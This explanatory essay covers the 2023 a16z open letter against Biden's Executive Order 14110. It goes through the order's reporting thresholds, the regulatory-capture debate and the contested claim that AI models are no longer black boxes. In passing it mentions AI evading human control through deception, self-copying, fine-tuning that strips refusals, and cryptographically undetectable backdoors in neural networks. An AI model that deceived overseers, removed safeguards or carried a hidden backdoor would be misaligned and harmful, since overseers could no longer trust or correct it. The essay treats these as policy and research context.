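# The a16z letter to President Biden on open-source AI and Executive Order 14110 (2023)

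## The executive order, the letter and the signers' case

On 30 October 2023 President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which instructed US federal agencies on artificial intelligence (AI). Four days later the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) published an open letter to Biden criticising the order. The signers, who were investors, startup founders and researchers, objected to its definition of a "dual-use foundation model", a large general-purpose AI model that could pose serious risks to security or public health. They also expected the order's reporting rules to hurt small companies and open-source AI. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, according to the notes in CounselStack's *15 U.S.C. Chapter 119*. In July 2026 Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia, IBM and other companies signed a similar letter, which AI News covered in *Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia, IBM, others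 back open-weight AI*.

### Open weights and open source

A trained AI model is, in practice, a very large file of numbers called model weights. Training sets these numbers, and they determine the model's output for any input. Someone who has the file can run the model on their own machines, where the developer cannot see how it is used. They can also fine-tune the model, which means training it a little further on new examples, and this can remove the refusals that the developer trained into it.

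OpenAI and Anthropic keep the weights of their leading models on their own servers and sell access over the internet. Other developers release open-weight models, publishing the weights for anyone to download and alter. "Open source" is an older and stricter term from software, where it means code that anyone may read, use and change. Ho and Liang (2024), of Stanford University, pointed out that people apply it loosely to AI models, whose openness also depends on how much access outsiders have to the weights, training data, documentation and computing power. The letter's signers wrote "open source", but the dispute was mostly about open weights.

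### What the order required

The order is about 20,000 words long, by the count of Narayanan, Kapoor and Bommasani, in *What the executive order means for openness in AI*, and it covers visas, civil rights, consumer protection and a good deal else. The letter concerned only a few paragraphs. The most important is the definition in section 3(k). Under the official text, the Federal Register's *Executive Order 14110* (2023), a dual-use foundation model is an AI model that meets all of these conditions:

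- its training data are broad;
- it generally learns by self-supervision, meaning from raw data without human labels;
- it has at least tens of billions of parameters (for practical purposes, weights);
- it is useful across a wide range of contexts;
- it performs very well at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the national economy or public health and safety, or "could be easily modified" to do so.

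The definition gave three examples of such tasks. A model might make it substantially easier for non-experts to make or obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It might find and exploit software flaws automatically, well enough to enable powerful attacks on many kinds of target. Or it might evade human control or oversight through deception. The words "such as by" introduced the list, so other dangers could also count. A model still met the definition if its developer added safeguards against dangerous uses.

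In Section 4.2, Biden gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to require ongoing reports to the government from companies that were developing models that met the definition, or had shown an intent to. Companies had to describe their training activities and plans, including how they protected the training process from sophisticated attackers, and say who owned and held the weights and how they secured them. They also had to report the results of red-teaming (testing a model by trying to make it misbehave) and what they had done to fix any problems. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) was to write guidance for these tests. Until it did, companies had to report any tests they had run on a few named subjects, including biological weapons, software exploits and the model's ability to copy itself. Separately, anyone who acquired or possessed a very large computing cluster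 had to report its location and total computing power.

Section 4.2 required companies to report information, but not to obtain a licence or pass a test before releasing a model. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, a critic of the letter, argued in *AI 37 Moving Too Fast* (2023) that a company that had run no safety tests could comply by sending an email saying so. Biden imposed these duties under the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law that gives presidents power over private industry for national defence, so he needed no new statute from Congress.

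Until the Commerce Department settled its own technical conditions, the reporting duties applied to any model trained using more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA, the threshold was a thousand times lower, at 10^23. The duties also covered computing clusters whose machines were in one data centre, had fast enough links between them and could in theory perform 10^20 operations per second. A cluster of exactly that capacity, running at its maximum speed, would take about eleven and a half days to perform 10^26 operations.

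The order therefore contained two tests, a definition based on what a model could do and a provisional threshold based on how much computation was used to train it. Commerce had to consult the State, Defense and Energy departments and the Director of National Intelligence before replacing the threshold, and then update the conditions regularly. Much of the disagreement over the letter stems from different expectations about which test would govern in the long run.

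Section 4.6 of the order covered open weights and imposed no duties on developers. It acknowledged both "substantial benefits to innovation" and "substantial security risks", such as the removal of safeguards, in publishing the weights of a dual-use foundation model. Commerce had 270 days to consult companies, academics and civil society and to send the president a report with policy recommendations. NTIA, the agency that ran the consultation, later favoured research and monitoring over restrictions. Narayanan and his co-authors sorted the policies that might affect openness into six categories and found provisions from five of them in the order. They judged the order good news for openness on paper, but thought much depended on the details.

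### The letter and its signers

Martin Casado, a general partner at a16z, posted the letter on X on 3 November 2023. It circulated as images, and later accounts mostly paraphrase it. The signers included a16z's founders, Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz; Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta; the programmer John Carmack; and the economist Tyler Cowen. The Press Herald also named Amjad Masad, chief executive of the coding company Replit; Arthur Mensch of the French AI developer Mistral; and Tobi Lütke, chief executive of the e-commerce company Shopify, who had already tweeted that "AI regulation is a terrible idea". Most of these people were funding or running young companies, but LeCun worked for one of the largest technology firms in the world, itself a major publisher of open-weight models, so the letter's supporters and opponents did not divide neatly into small firms and large ones.

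According to Mowshowitz, who disagreed with the letter but thought it far better than most advocacy for open source, it raised two complaints. The first was that the order's definition of a dual-use foundation model was too broad, since it already covered much of the AI industry and would catch small companies' models. The second was that the order might place undue restrictions on open-source AI, despite the government's long tradition of supporting open-source software. The signers argued that holding back open models would weaken cybersecurity, and that a requirement to show that models are safe would leave the field to a few big technology companies. *The Stifling Potential of Biden's Executive Order on AI* (Le, 2024) adds that the signers invited the administration to discuss rules that would leave room for open-source development. Colin McNamara, an engineer who backed the letter, stressed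 transparency in *Open Source AI* (2023), a post from the same day, arguing that outsiders can find the biases and weaknesses of an open model, while closed models often lack oversight.

The letter was short and left out much of the argument. Casado gave more of it a month later in a written statement for a Senate forum on AI risk. By then Steven Sinofsky, a former head of Microsoft's Windows division and a board partner at a16z, had published a long essay on the order that linked to the letter. Andrew Ng, who co-founded the Google Brain research group and the teaching company Coursera, was making similar points in public at the time.

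### A definition that could grow

Section 3(k) sets no threshold for "high levels of performance," serious risk or ease of modification. The last omission is a particular problem for open models because a developer that publishes its weights, unlike a company that keeps them private, cannot control who modifies them and has to guess what others will manage to do.

*Regulating AI by Executive Order is the Real AI Risk* (Sinofsky, 2023) took this further, arguing that even weak language models, and the internet without them, already help people with the listed dangers, so that "everything that exists already fits within these definitions". This overstates the definition's reach, since it covers only models with at least tens of billions of parameters, and a model that merely repeats what a web search would turn up does not obviously lower any barrier substantially. The essay argues more convincingly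 that officials given a broad definition will tend to use all of it, because no agency wants to be blamed for an attack it could have prevented. Sinofsky's precedent was encryption, which the US government once treated as a munition, using language about national security much like that of section 3(k). Campaigners printed the forbidden code on T-shirts to show how odd the rule was. In Sinofsky's view, secure online commerce might not exist if the government had kept the rule.

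Mowshowitz reasonably asked the signers which of the three dangers listed in the definition they wanted to remove. The letter did not specify one, and it proposed no other definition. The signers feared that the reporting rules would expand. Mowshowitz, a well-informed opponent, also thought the rules would probably develop into testing requirements, but he welcomed that.

Sinofsky also objected to the numerical thresholds. He argued that any limit set in today's terms will look arbitrary in a few years, as a rule based on the 255 rows of early spreadsheets would now, and that engineers will work around it in the meantime. His complaints about vague words and precise numbers are consistent, because he opposed regulating AI at this stage at all. He argued that AI in 2023 was about as mature as the personal computer in 1990, when nobody could usefully have certified software as free of bugs.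 Microsoft's own "Trustworthy Computing" programme came after two decades of experience with failures. Doctors and architects who use AI are already answerable for their work under existing law. Sinofsky also disliked the use of an executive order, because it skips the public debate that a statute goes through and the next president can undo it.

Ng (2023), in *Keep Open Source Free*, came closer to offering an alternative, proposing that governments regulate applications of AI and leave the underlying technology alone. A rule for medical software would then bind whoever sells the software, whichever model it runs on. This works well where there is a seller or an employer to hold responsible, but it does less to address the dangers in section 3(k), where the worry is a person who has the model weights on a hard drive and intends to break the law anyway.

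### Who can afford the rules

The economic argument is that much of the cost of compliance does not depend on a company's size. Two full-time compliance staff would be a trivial expense for Microsoft but a tenth of the workforce at a twenty-person startup. Casado told the Press Herald that reporting to the government would probably make new technology harder and more expensive to develop, and Le notes that startups seldom have anyone who works only on compliance. Sinofsky counted 29 senior executive-branch posts with a role in carrying out the order, and thought that only the largest companies could deal with them all. The essay says that small software firms already struggle with the security certifications they need to sell to many customers. The critics thought the reporting rules worked against Biden's promise, in section 2(b) of the order, to keep the market open so that "small developers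 and entrepreneurs can continue to drive innovation".

The concern about cost leads to one about regulatory capture, in which rules end up serving the established firms they are meant to restrain. Some critics thought this was deliberate. Ng told the Australian Financial Review, in remarks reprinted in Platformer's *Biden seeks to rein in AI*, that some large technology companies were "creating fear of AI leading to human extinction" to avoid competing with open source. LeCun made similar accusations against OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind on X. Some circumstantial evidence supported the suspicion. Biden and Vice President Harris had met the heads of Google, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI in May 2023, and in July the White House had secured voluntary safety commitments from seven companies, nearly all of them large or very well funded. Le goes further, saying that the administration consulted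 only the leaders of big technology companies before the order.

Still, the evidence for a plot is thin. Meta was one of the seven companies, and it had strong reason to protect open weights. Sinofsky suspected that incumbents had proposed the 10^26 threshold because it would not get in their way, but admitted he had no idea where the number came from. Mowshowitz was confident that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, had not arranged it, and pointed out that Bruce Reed, the official in charge of Biden's AI policy, was known for hostility to big technology firms. The more careful version of the argument, which requires no plot, is that rules officials write to restrain large companies can still favour them, because large companies can comply with them more easily. Mowshowitz accepted that this happens often. Whether it would have happened here depends on how many small companies the rules could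 have reached.

### Security, research and China

Casado's Senate statement of 6 December, *The Greatest Technological Risks in the AI Era* (Casado, 2023), makes the positive case for openness under the heading "Prohibition of Open Source AI". The order did not prohibit open-source AI, and the text below the heading uses the more cautious phrase "prohibiting or inhibiting". Casado first argues that openness improves security, because when anyone can read a program, thousands of people look for its flaws, and they find and fix them sooner than a single company would. In closed systems, a flaw can go unnoticed for a long time, leaving customers exposed. Casado compares this open scrutiny to peer review and concludes that it makes heavy regulation unnecessary.

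Long experience with ordinary software supports this argument. How far it applies to AI is less clear, because a reader can follow lines of code but cannot follow billions of weights in the same way. Casado addressed this difficulty in one sentence, saying that recent advances had solved the "black box" problem, and the letter contains a very similar sentence. Part of the argument does not depend on that claim. Outsiders with the weights can run tests that a company offering only paid access might forbid or never think of, and they can publish what they find. Fixing flaws is harder, because the developer of an open-weight model can release a corrected version but cannot recall the copies that people have already downloaded.

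The point about academic research is simpler, and I doubt that many opponents of the letter would reject it.

Probably few opponents of the letter would have rejected its point about academic research. Training a large language model usually costs more than a university can spend, so academics could not do much of the work without open models. Section 4.6 of Biden's order also listed research, including AI safety research, among the benefits that the consultation had to examine.

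In the statement's last argument, Casado says China's government is building AI into its military, surveillance and economic planning, and warns that the American lead over China "is not guaranteed". He argues that if the United States slows its own developers, it will lose ground in cybersecurity, intelligence and warfare, along with the chance to set norms that other countries adopt. In a later op-ed in The Wall Street Journal, a16z tied this to the startups it meets, thousands of which were building on open-source language models. It complained that the new AI Safety and Security Board, which Biden's order had told the Department of Homeland Security to create, sent those companies the wrong signal. Anyone in China can also download published weights, which is an obvious difficulty for the argument. The point about norms partly answers it, since a country whose models everyone builds on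 has some influence over how they work. Looking back on the period in *The State of American AI Policy*, Casado, Midha and Torenberg (2025) counted China's rapid progress among the things that had since changed minds in Washington.

### A milder statement from the same week

LeCun and Mensch signed both the a16z letter and a milder text, Mozilla's *Joint Statement on AI Safety and Openness*, which came out in the week of the order. Ng and Anjney Midha of a16z also signed Mozilla's statement. It presents openness as a range of approaches, from open source to open science, and as a means to safety because it lets independent researchers study what models do and new companies enter the field. One of the statement's aims is to help regulators adopt tools for monitoring large AI systems. A person could sign it and still accept the reporting duties in section 4.2 of the order.

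## Would the rules have reached small companies and open models?

The rules would almost certainly not have reached small companies or open models under the threshold in force from October 2023, except perhaps in biology. The signers worried about the broad definition in section 3(k), while their critics pointed to the provisional threshold of 10^26 operations in section 4.2(b). A twenty-person startup with a 30-billion-parameter model might reasonably have wondered whether it met the definition, but a simple calculation would have shown that it was below the threshold.

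### How much is 10^26 operations?

A standard approximation of a language model's training compute is six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens (word fragments) in the training text. For each token, every parameter is used in one multiplication and one addition when the model makes its prediction, and in about four more operations when the training program calculates how to adjust the parameters. Commerce also counted a multiplication followed by an addition as two operations in the reporting rule it proposed in September 2024, the Federal Register's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024).

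When the letter came out, the best-known American open-weight model was Meta's Llama 2. Its largest version had 70 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on 2 trillion tokens:

6 × (70 × 10^9) × (2 × 10^12) = 8.4 × 10^23 operations

This is about 120 times below the threshold. The same sum for some later open-weight models, using their developers' published figures, gives:

| Model | Parameters used per token | Training tokens | Training compute | Times below 10^26 |
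|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B (Meta, July 2023) | 70 billion | 2 trillion | 8.4 × 10^23 | 120 |
| Llama 3.1 405B (Meta, July 2024) | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 3.8 × 10^25 | 2.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3 (DeepSeek, December 2024) | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10^24 | 30 |
| Kimi K2 (Moonshot AI, July 2025) | 32 billion | 15.5 trillion | 3.0 × 10^24 | 34 |

Meta's training compute grew 45-fold in a year, and another 45-fold increase would have taken it well past the threshold. The two Chinese models are much larger in total than the table suggests, but they use only a small part of the network for each token, which keeps the compute down.

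The cost of a training run of 10^26 operations depends on the chips and the rental price. Nvidia's H100, commonly used for this work in 2023 and 2024, can perform about 10^15 operations per second at the usual precision. If a developer gets 40% of that and pays $2 per chip-hour, the run takes about 70 million chip-hours and costs about $140 million. At $4 per chip-hour, the cost doubles. Neither figure includes staff, data or failed experiments.

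Reporting would have cost far less than training. Commerce estimated that its proposed rule would take new respondents a total of 5,000 hours a year, and it expected at most 15 of them. Divided equally among 15 companies, that is about 330 hours each, or roughly $67,000 at $200 an hour. The cheaper of the two training runs costs about two thousand times as much. Even if Commerce's estimate was ten times too low, a company's reporting would have cost less than 1% of that run.

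The signers' argument about fixed costs is therefore weak for this rule, because a startup that has spent $140 million on computing can afford two compliance staff.

The complaint about small developers did fit the rules for biology as Biden had written them. A run at the order's lower threshold for biological models, 10^23 operations, costs about $140,000 on the same assumptions. A small biotechnology company or a university laboratory could spend that, and Commerce's draft definition of a "company" explicitly allowed for academic institutions and research centres. Commerce left biological models to a separate survey, so its draft does not show how heavy their developers' duties would have been.

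### The critics' replies

In *AI 37 Moving Too Fast*, Mowshowitz answered the letter directly and conceded that the order's definition of "AI" itself was poorly chosen, both too broad and open to loopholes. Mowshowitz wanted to see alternatives, but did not concede anything on dual-use models, and read the letter as asking that small companies be free to train models that make weapons or powerful cyberattacks easier, without telling the government what precautions they had taken.

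That criticism is a little unfair. A small company might be willing to report a dangerous model but still object to having to determine whether its model is dangerous, when the definition also covers what other people could easily turn it into. But the provisional threshold spared companies this assessment, and the letter's critics could fairly point to it.

Mowshowitz's more interesting reply was to the claim that safety requirements would leave the field to big technology companies. If only the largest companies could show that an advanced model was safe, Mowshowitz saw three options, which were to let only those companies build such models, let anyone build them without showing that they are safe, or have nobody build them. The signers seemed to want the second. Mowshowitz thought only the first and third were acceptable for a model that could cause a catastrophe, and had a good deal of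 sympathy for the third. This disagreement depends on how dangerous future models will be, and hardly at all on the cost of filling in forms. Mowshowitz also accepted that models might not become that dangerous right at 10^26 operations.

Narayanan and colleagues, like the signers, wanted AI to stay open, but they found the order mostly good news. Their main fears were licensing and liability, and the order contained neither. They argued that as training gets cheaper, enforcing a licensing system would require increasingly intrusive global surveillance, and that serious liability for developers would amount to a ban on publishing weights. Every open model at the time fell well below the reporting rule's threshold of 10^26 operations, so they did not regard the rule as a "deal breaker". They also welcomed parts of the order that bear on competition, such as its instructions to the Federal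 Trade Commission and a pilot programme to give academic researchers more computing power.

They still had reservations about the threshold. They doubted that any criterion fixed in advance could predict how risky a particular model would be. If reporting proved burdensome, some developers might keep their models just under the threshold, which would split the industry into two tiers. They also thought the government's register of large training runs might lead to licensing.

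One of their criticisms is that fine-tuning can change a model's behaviour a great deal without triggering a report. For small companies, this is reassuring. Most AI startups adapt someone else's large model instead of training one from scratch, and the computation they add is tiny. The thousands of startups that a16z described as building on open-source language models would have had nothing to report.

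### Cheaper computing and rules that grow

The signers had a good answer to the arithmetic. The threshold was a fixed number of operations, but the price of an operation keeps falling. If the price halves every two years, a run that costs $140 million today will cost $35 million in four years and a little over $4 million in ten. A threshold left unchanged for that long would cover fairly ordinary startups. Commerce also expected the number of companies covered to rise as AI advanced, although it thought updating the technical conditions might limit the increase.

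The order directed Commerce to update the threshold but left open whether to raise or lower it. An official worried about dangerous capabilities might well have lowered it, because as training methods improve, the same number of operations produces a more capable model. DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-V3 with less than a tenth of the compute of Llama 3.1 405B, and it did better on most of the tests that DeepSeek published. Regulators would have to keep lowering the threshold to track capability but keep raising it to spare small companies, so the signers were right that 10^26 could not serve both purposes for long.

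They also feared that reporting requirements would lead to heavier regulation, and within months there was some evidence for this in California. The order had made training compute a familiar quantity for lawmakers to regulate, and SB 1047, a bill introduced there in February 2024, used the same threshold of 10^26 operations. It would have required developers to write and follow safety protocols and to be able to shut down the models they controlled, and it would have let the state sue them over serious harm. But the final bill applied to newly trained models only if the training also cost more than $100 million, so falling prices would not have brought small developers under that part of it. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024.

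### The charge of regulatory capture

By early 2024, a16z was openly alleging regulatory capture. Ben Horowitz told Axios that parts of the order, including its approach to open-source software, were "stunningly obviously regulatory capture" (*AI startups and academics get louder in DC*, 2024). In a Wall Street Journal op-ed, a16z pointed to the membership of the AI Safety and Security Board. The AI companies on it were either among the world's largest companies or had taken significant funding from them, and all had publicly called for stronger regulation of AI models. Sam Altman had suggested monitoring the most powerful systems the way United Nations inspectors monitor weapons, and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, had warned that bad actors could repurpose open-source models.

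The companies' views are clear, but the board is weak evidence of capture. Section 4.3 of the order (Federal Register) set it up as an advisory committee on the use of AI in critical infrastructure and gave it no power over the reporting threshold. The order's approach to open weights, which Horowitz singled out, was a public consultation. Capture usually works by making a market expensive for new firms to enter, and $67,000 on top of $140 million would not have kept many out. The reporting duty also fell mainly on the large companies that had supposedly wanted it.

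a16z had its own money at stake. In a submission to the government, a16z's *Accelerating the American Scientific Enterprise* (2025), the firm described itself as a leading investor in startups and open-source AI developers. In December 2023, a month after the letter, it led an investment of about $415 million in Mistral, whose chief executive had signed. None of this makes the letter's arguments wrong, but it is the same kind of evidence that a16z used against the companies on the board.

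The large companies' positions did not match what the charge of regulatory capture would predict. The op-ed quoted Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, among supporters of stronger safeguards. Yet Microsoft and a16z issued a joint statement, *AI for Startups*, that backed open-source AI as a way to encourage innovation and competition.

### What Commerce did with the order

On 26 January 2024, Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo said at a Stanford event that the administration was preparing to make companies disclose their large training runs, according to Akin Gump's *White House Announces New Rules Requiring Tech Companies to Inform Government* (2024). The same day, Commerce sent a compulsory survey to companies it had identified as developing or planning models trained at that scale, but it did not publish their names. In July 2024, Commerce official Thea Kendler told senators that the department's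 surveys under the Defense Production Act were "highly confidential and bespoke", according to the Senate Banking Committee's hearing record, *Advancing National Security Through Export Controls, Investment Security* (2026).

In September 2024 Commerce proposed a permanent rule to replace the survey. The Bureau of Industry and Security's press release, *Commerce Proposes Reporting Requirements for Frontier AI Developers and Compute Providers* (2024), said the rule was for "the world's leading AI developers and cloud providers". A company would have had to notify Commerce by email every quarter if it was carrying out a training run of more than 10^26 operations, or planned one within six months. Commerce would then have sent questions, and the company would have had 30 days to answer. A company with nothing new to report would still have had to confirm this for seven more quarters before it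 could stop.

This was more work than the single email Mowshowitz had imagined, and Commerce could ask about subjects beyond those listed. The rules gave Commerce no power to delay or forbid the release of a model. A developer of open weights would have had to say how it protected them, but could truthfully have answered that it had published them.

Commerce followed the critics' reading on the question that divided them from the signers. Its draft repeated the definition from section 3(k) almost word for word, but made a company's duty to notify depend on the number of operations or the size of its computing cluster. Commerce also narrowed the test for clusters by raising the minimum speed of the links between machines from 100 to 300 gigabits per second. It estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds, all of them "well-resourced technology companies".

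In the analysis behind that reassurance, Commerce judged whether a company was small by its revenue, up to $47 million a year, and its workforce, up to 1,500 people, but not by how much money it had raised. A new AI developer can raise hundreds of millions of dollars before it sells anything, so it could count as small and still train a model above the threshold. There cannot have been many such companies if the total was 15 at most, but they are the kind that venture capital firms fund.

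The Americans for Prosperity Foundation (2024), a free-market advocacy group, asked Commerce to withdraw even this rule, arguing that it was burdensome, put confidential business information at risk and misused the Defense Production Act. The last objection would apply no matter how few companies had to report.

Commerce had not finished the rule when President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025. In a follow-up order, reproduced in the notes to the U.S. Code, Trump told agencies to suspend, revise or rescind actions taken under Biden's order that conflicted with the new policy. Biden's order had lasted less than fifteen months, too short to learn whether its reporting requirements would have become licensing requirements.

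Because the survey was confidential, nobody outside the government and the companies knows for certain whether a developer of open-weight models ever had to answer it. Meta, worth more than a trillion dollars by late 2024, is the most likely candidate. Llama 3.1 405B stayed under the threshold, but the order also covered companies that intended to cross it and owners of very large clusters. In October 2024 Mark Zuckerberg said that Meta was training its next models on more than 100,000 H100 chips, which together can perform about 10^20 operations per second, roughly the order's threshold for a cluster.

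### Thresholds in later laws

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, also uses a compute threshold. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if training it took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of Biden's figure. Llama 3.1 405B is above that line, so the European threshold did reach a leading open-weight model. Ng had complained in *Keep Open Source Free* that the Act placed onerous reporting requirements on developers of foundation models, including those planning to release open-source code. The final Act excuses many open-source developers from part of the paperwork, but not if their models pose systemic risk.

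California tried again in 2025 with SB 53, which Newsom signed that September. It covers developers that train models with more than 10^26 operations and reserves its heaviest duties, such as publishing a plan for managing catastrophic risks, for those with annual revenue above $500 million. The revenue test addresses falling compute prices, because a startup that crosses the compute threshold in 2030 will have only the lighter duties until its revenue exceeds that amount. The scope could still change. Encode (2025), an advocacy group, wrote in a letter supporting the bill that the state's Attorney General might act to revise which companies it covered, but the final law leaves such changes to the legislature.

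a16z still objects to rules of this type. Its head of AI policy, Matt Perault, discussed the difficulty of choosing thresholds in The Cognitive Revolution's *a16z on Protecting Little Tech*, where the firm's principle was to regulate harmful uses of AI and leave research and development alone. The Trump administration has also opposed state regulation. An order that the White House issued in December 2025 set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court.

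Trump's order on advanced models, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), dropped compute as a criterion. Under the order, signed on 2 June, the director of the National Security Agency decides which models count as "covered frontier models", using classified tests of their ability to carry out cyberattacks. Developers may then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. Agencies had until 1 August to settle the definition, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*.

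A capability test like this is closer to section 3(k) of Biden's order than to the computing threshold that replaced it in practice. A small company cannot calculate whether its model is covered, particularly when the tests are secret. Unlike Biden's reporting rules, however, the new scheme is voluntary, and section 3(c) of the new order says that nothing in that part authorises mandatory licensing. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues at the law firm Skadden nevertheless thought, in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026), that the scheme could become a foundation for more substantial federal oversight, much as the letter's signers had said of Biden's rules.

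a16z was also among the signers of the July 2026 letter in defence of open-weight models, as AI News reported. By then a different kind of restriction was under discussion. Chinese companies had developed many of the world's most popular open models, and Commerce had considered blocking access to their software in 2025, according to an Axios report cited by SiliconANGLE (2026). A startup that builds on Chinese weights would feel a ban of that kind at once, however little computing it used itself.

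## The claim that AI models were no longer black boxes

The signers also claimed that AI models were no longer black boxes, and safety researchers attacked this claim more sharply than anything else in the letter. People who want AI safety rules often call models "black boxes" because nobody can see the logic behind a model's output. The signers replied that "recent advancements in the AI sector have resolved this issue", and that this ensured the integrity of open-source models. They did not name the advancements. *Do experts understand what's going on inside AIs?* quotes the full sentence. It is a page on the website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, two prominent critics of AI development.

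The argument that openness improves security is incomplete without this claim. If anyone could see why a model acts as it does, publishing its weights would let the public check that it was safe. Without that ability, outsiders can still run and test the model, but they cannot inspect it for dangers their tests miss.

The signers wrote about the logic behind a model's conclusions, which downloading the weights does not reveal. Their claim is easier to defend in the sense used by security testers, who call a test "black box" when they cannot see inside the system, because publishing the weights ends that restriction.

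### Three versions of the sentence

Casado, a computer scientist by training, slightly reworded the claim from the letter of 3 November 2023 in his Senate statement of 6 December, which he submitted without the other signers. He wrote that critics call the models' reasoning not "explainable" and that "recent advances by the AI industry have now solved this problem".

a16z also sent the claim to the House of Lords, whose Communications and Digital Committee was studying large language models. The committee had called for evidence between July and September 2023, according to techUK's *House of Lords inquiry report on LLMs released*, but If Anyone Builds It places a16z's submission after the letter to Biden. The black-box sentence is the same as in the letter. Other passages of Andreessen Horowitz's *written evidence on Large Language Models* closely follow the Senate statement, with Britain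 substituted for the United States. The substitution was incomplete, and the section on national security still opens by telling British peers that "America's AI leadership is crucial". The Lords evidence was therefore probably the last of the three, though its exact date is unclear.

### Why having the weights is not enough

If a bank writes a program that refuses a loan to anyone earning less than a set amount, a programmer can find that rule in the code, change the amount and predict the effect. A neural network trained on the bank's past decisions might learn a similar rule, but no line of code would contain it. The rule would be spread over many weights, each of which is also used in other calculations.

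In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, compares training a model to growing a plant. He explains that developers choose the conditions, but the resulting structure is hard to predict or explain. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* contrasts this with Deep Blue, the IBM chess computer that beat Garry Kasparov. Deep Blue's engineers could have explained what every number in it meant, because they had put each one there for a purpose. Someone with the weights of a language model can read every number in it, including the intermediate results of each calculation, and still not know what most of them contribute.

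"Integrity" was an especially poor choice, because in computer security it means that nobody has tampered with a system. In 2022, Shafi Goldwasser and three other cryptographers had shown that a dishonest developer could plant a backdoor, a secret trigger that changes a model's output, in certain simple neural networks. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, nobody could detect it in any practical amount of time, even with the complete network and its training data. The proof does not cover large language models, but it shows that access to the weights does not in general guarantee integrity.

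### The state of the art in autumn 2023

Interpretability researchers try to explain a model's behaviour from its internal computations. The signers did not name the advance they were referring to. The most likely candidate is *Towards Monosemanticity*, which Trenton Bricken, Adly Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic published in October 2023, a month before the letter.

"Towards Monosemanticity" addressed a problem with neurons, the small units whose activity a network passes from one stage to the next. Most neurons do not stand for a single concept, which makes them hard to interpret. One neuron in the paper's model responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. A network can represent more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own combination of neurons, which researchers call superposition.

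The Anthropic team studied a language model with a single layer, containing 512 neurons. They recorded the neurons' activity on billions of fragments of text and trained a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, to rewrite each record as a sum:

x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₙdₙ

Here x is the list of 512 activity levels, b is a constant, each d is a fixed pattern across the neurons, and each f, which is zero or above, measures how strongly that pattern is present. In the version the team examined most closely, n was 4,096. Training penalised both the error in the sum and the total size of the f values. The second penalty pushes most f values to zero, so a handful of patterns has to account for each piece of text.

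Many of the patterns, which the team called features, had a recognisable meaning. There were features for DNA sequences, legal language and Hebrew, and Astral Codex Ten's *The Story So Far* mentions one for "God". The features also affected the output. When the researchers forced the feature for Arabic script to a high value, the model wrote Arabic.

This was an important result, but it came from a very small model. The largest Llama 2 model has 80 layers with 28,672 such neurons in each, or about 2.3 million in all, nearly 4,500 times as many as Anthropic's model. Bricken and colleagues listed scaling the method up to leading models among the most important open questions. They had no agreed way to measure whether a set of features was good, and they had not analysed the model's attention mechanism, which moves information between words. A list of features also does not explain how a model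 combines them to reach an answer.

Earlier that year, OpenAI had tried a different method, using GPT-4 to write explanations of the 307,200 neurons in GPT-2, a much older model. Only a little over 1,000 explanations scored well at predicting when their neuron would be active. Neither project came close to solving the black-box problem, and neither team claimed to have solved it.

### The rebuttals and the admissions

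The blogger Scott Alexander published an early rebuttal on 29 February 2024, in a post preserved in Scene Wiki's *A16Z*. Discussing the Lords evidence, Alexander wrote that no AI researcher would support the claim, "despite some recent promising first steps". Alexander thought a16z either did not understand the basics of a field it was investing in or was committing perjury.

Neel Nanda, who leads the interpretability team at Google DeepMind, said that almost any machine learning researcher should have known the statement was false, and that it was "not within the bounds of reasonable misinterpretation". *If Anyone Builds It* quotes him alongside Leo Gao of OpenAI, who in 2024 thought it accurate to say that "we don't understand how neural networks work".

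In early June 2024 the journalist Garrison Lovely drew attention to replies from two of the letter's signers. John Carmack said that he "hadn't proofread" the letter, and that the sentence was "clearly incorrect, but I don't care much about that issue". Casado, when pressed, conceded that the claim was not true. Mowshowitz (2024), in *AI #68*, thanked Casado for this and challenged the other signers to do the same. He thought most of them must have known that the claim was false and important, so they had either not read the letter, missed the sentence or not cared.

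Carmack's answer is believable, since people often sign open letters because they agree with the overall message. But signatures from well-known engineers and scientists do much to make such a letter persuasive to a president, who cannot check the technical claims without help. Yann LeCun's signature is the hardest to explain. He shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks and was better placed than almost anyone to spot the mistake, but he does not seem to have said publicly why he signed.

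The concessions appeared on social media, while the original claim had gone to the White House, the Senate and the House of Lords. *If Anyone Builds It* reports no known attempt by a16z or the signers to correct the record with either government. That report comes from committed opponents of a16z, but no correction has surfaced elsewhere. Despite the claim, a House of Commons committee wrote in *Governance of AI* in May 2024 that at least some AI operates as a black box, whose reasoning "may be strictly unknowable".

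### Did researchers invite the mistake?

In May 2024, a critic argued on the forum LessWrong that interpretability researchers were partly to blame. Anthropic had just announced that sparse autoencoders also found interpretable features in a large commercial model. The critic accepted that Anthropic's researchers had been open about what remained to be done, but thought such headline claims helped give politicians the impression that the problem was solved or soon would be. The critic therefore argued that researchers should write defensively, considering how others might misuse their words.

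Other users thought this unfair. Chris Olah, who leads Anthropic's interpretability work, had told the New York Times that what once seemed the scariest obstacle no longer looked like a roadblock, but he had also said that many other challenges lay ahead. One commenter rejected the idea that hype had misled a16z and accused the firm of plainly lying to governments.

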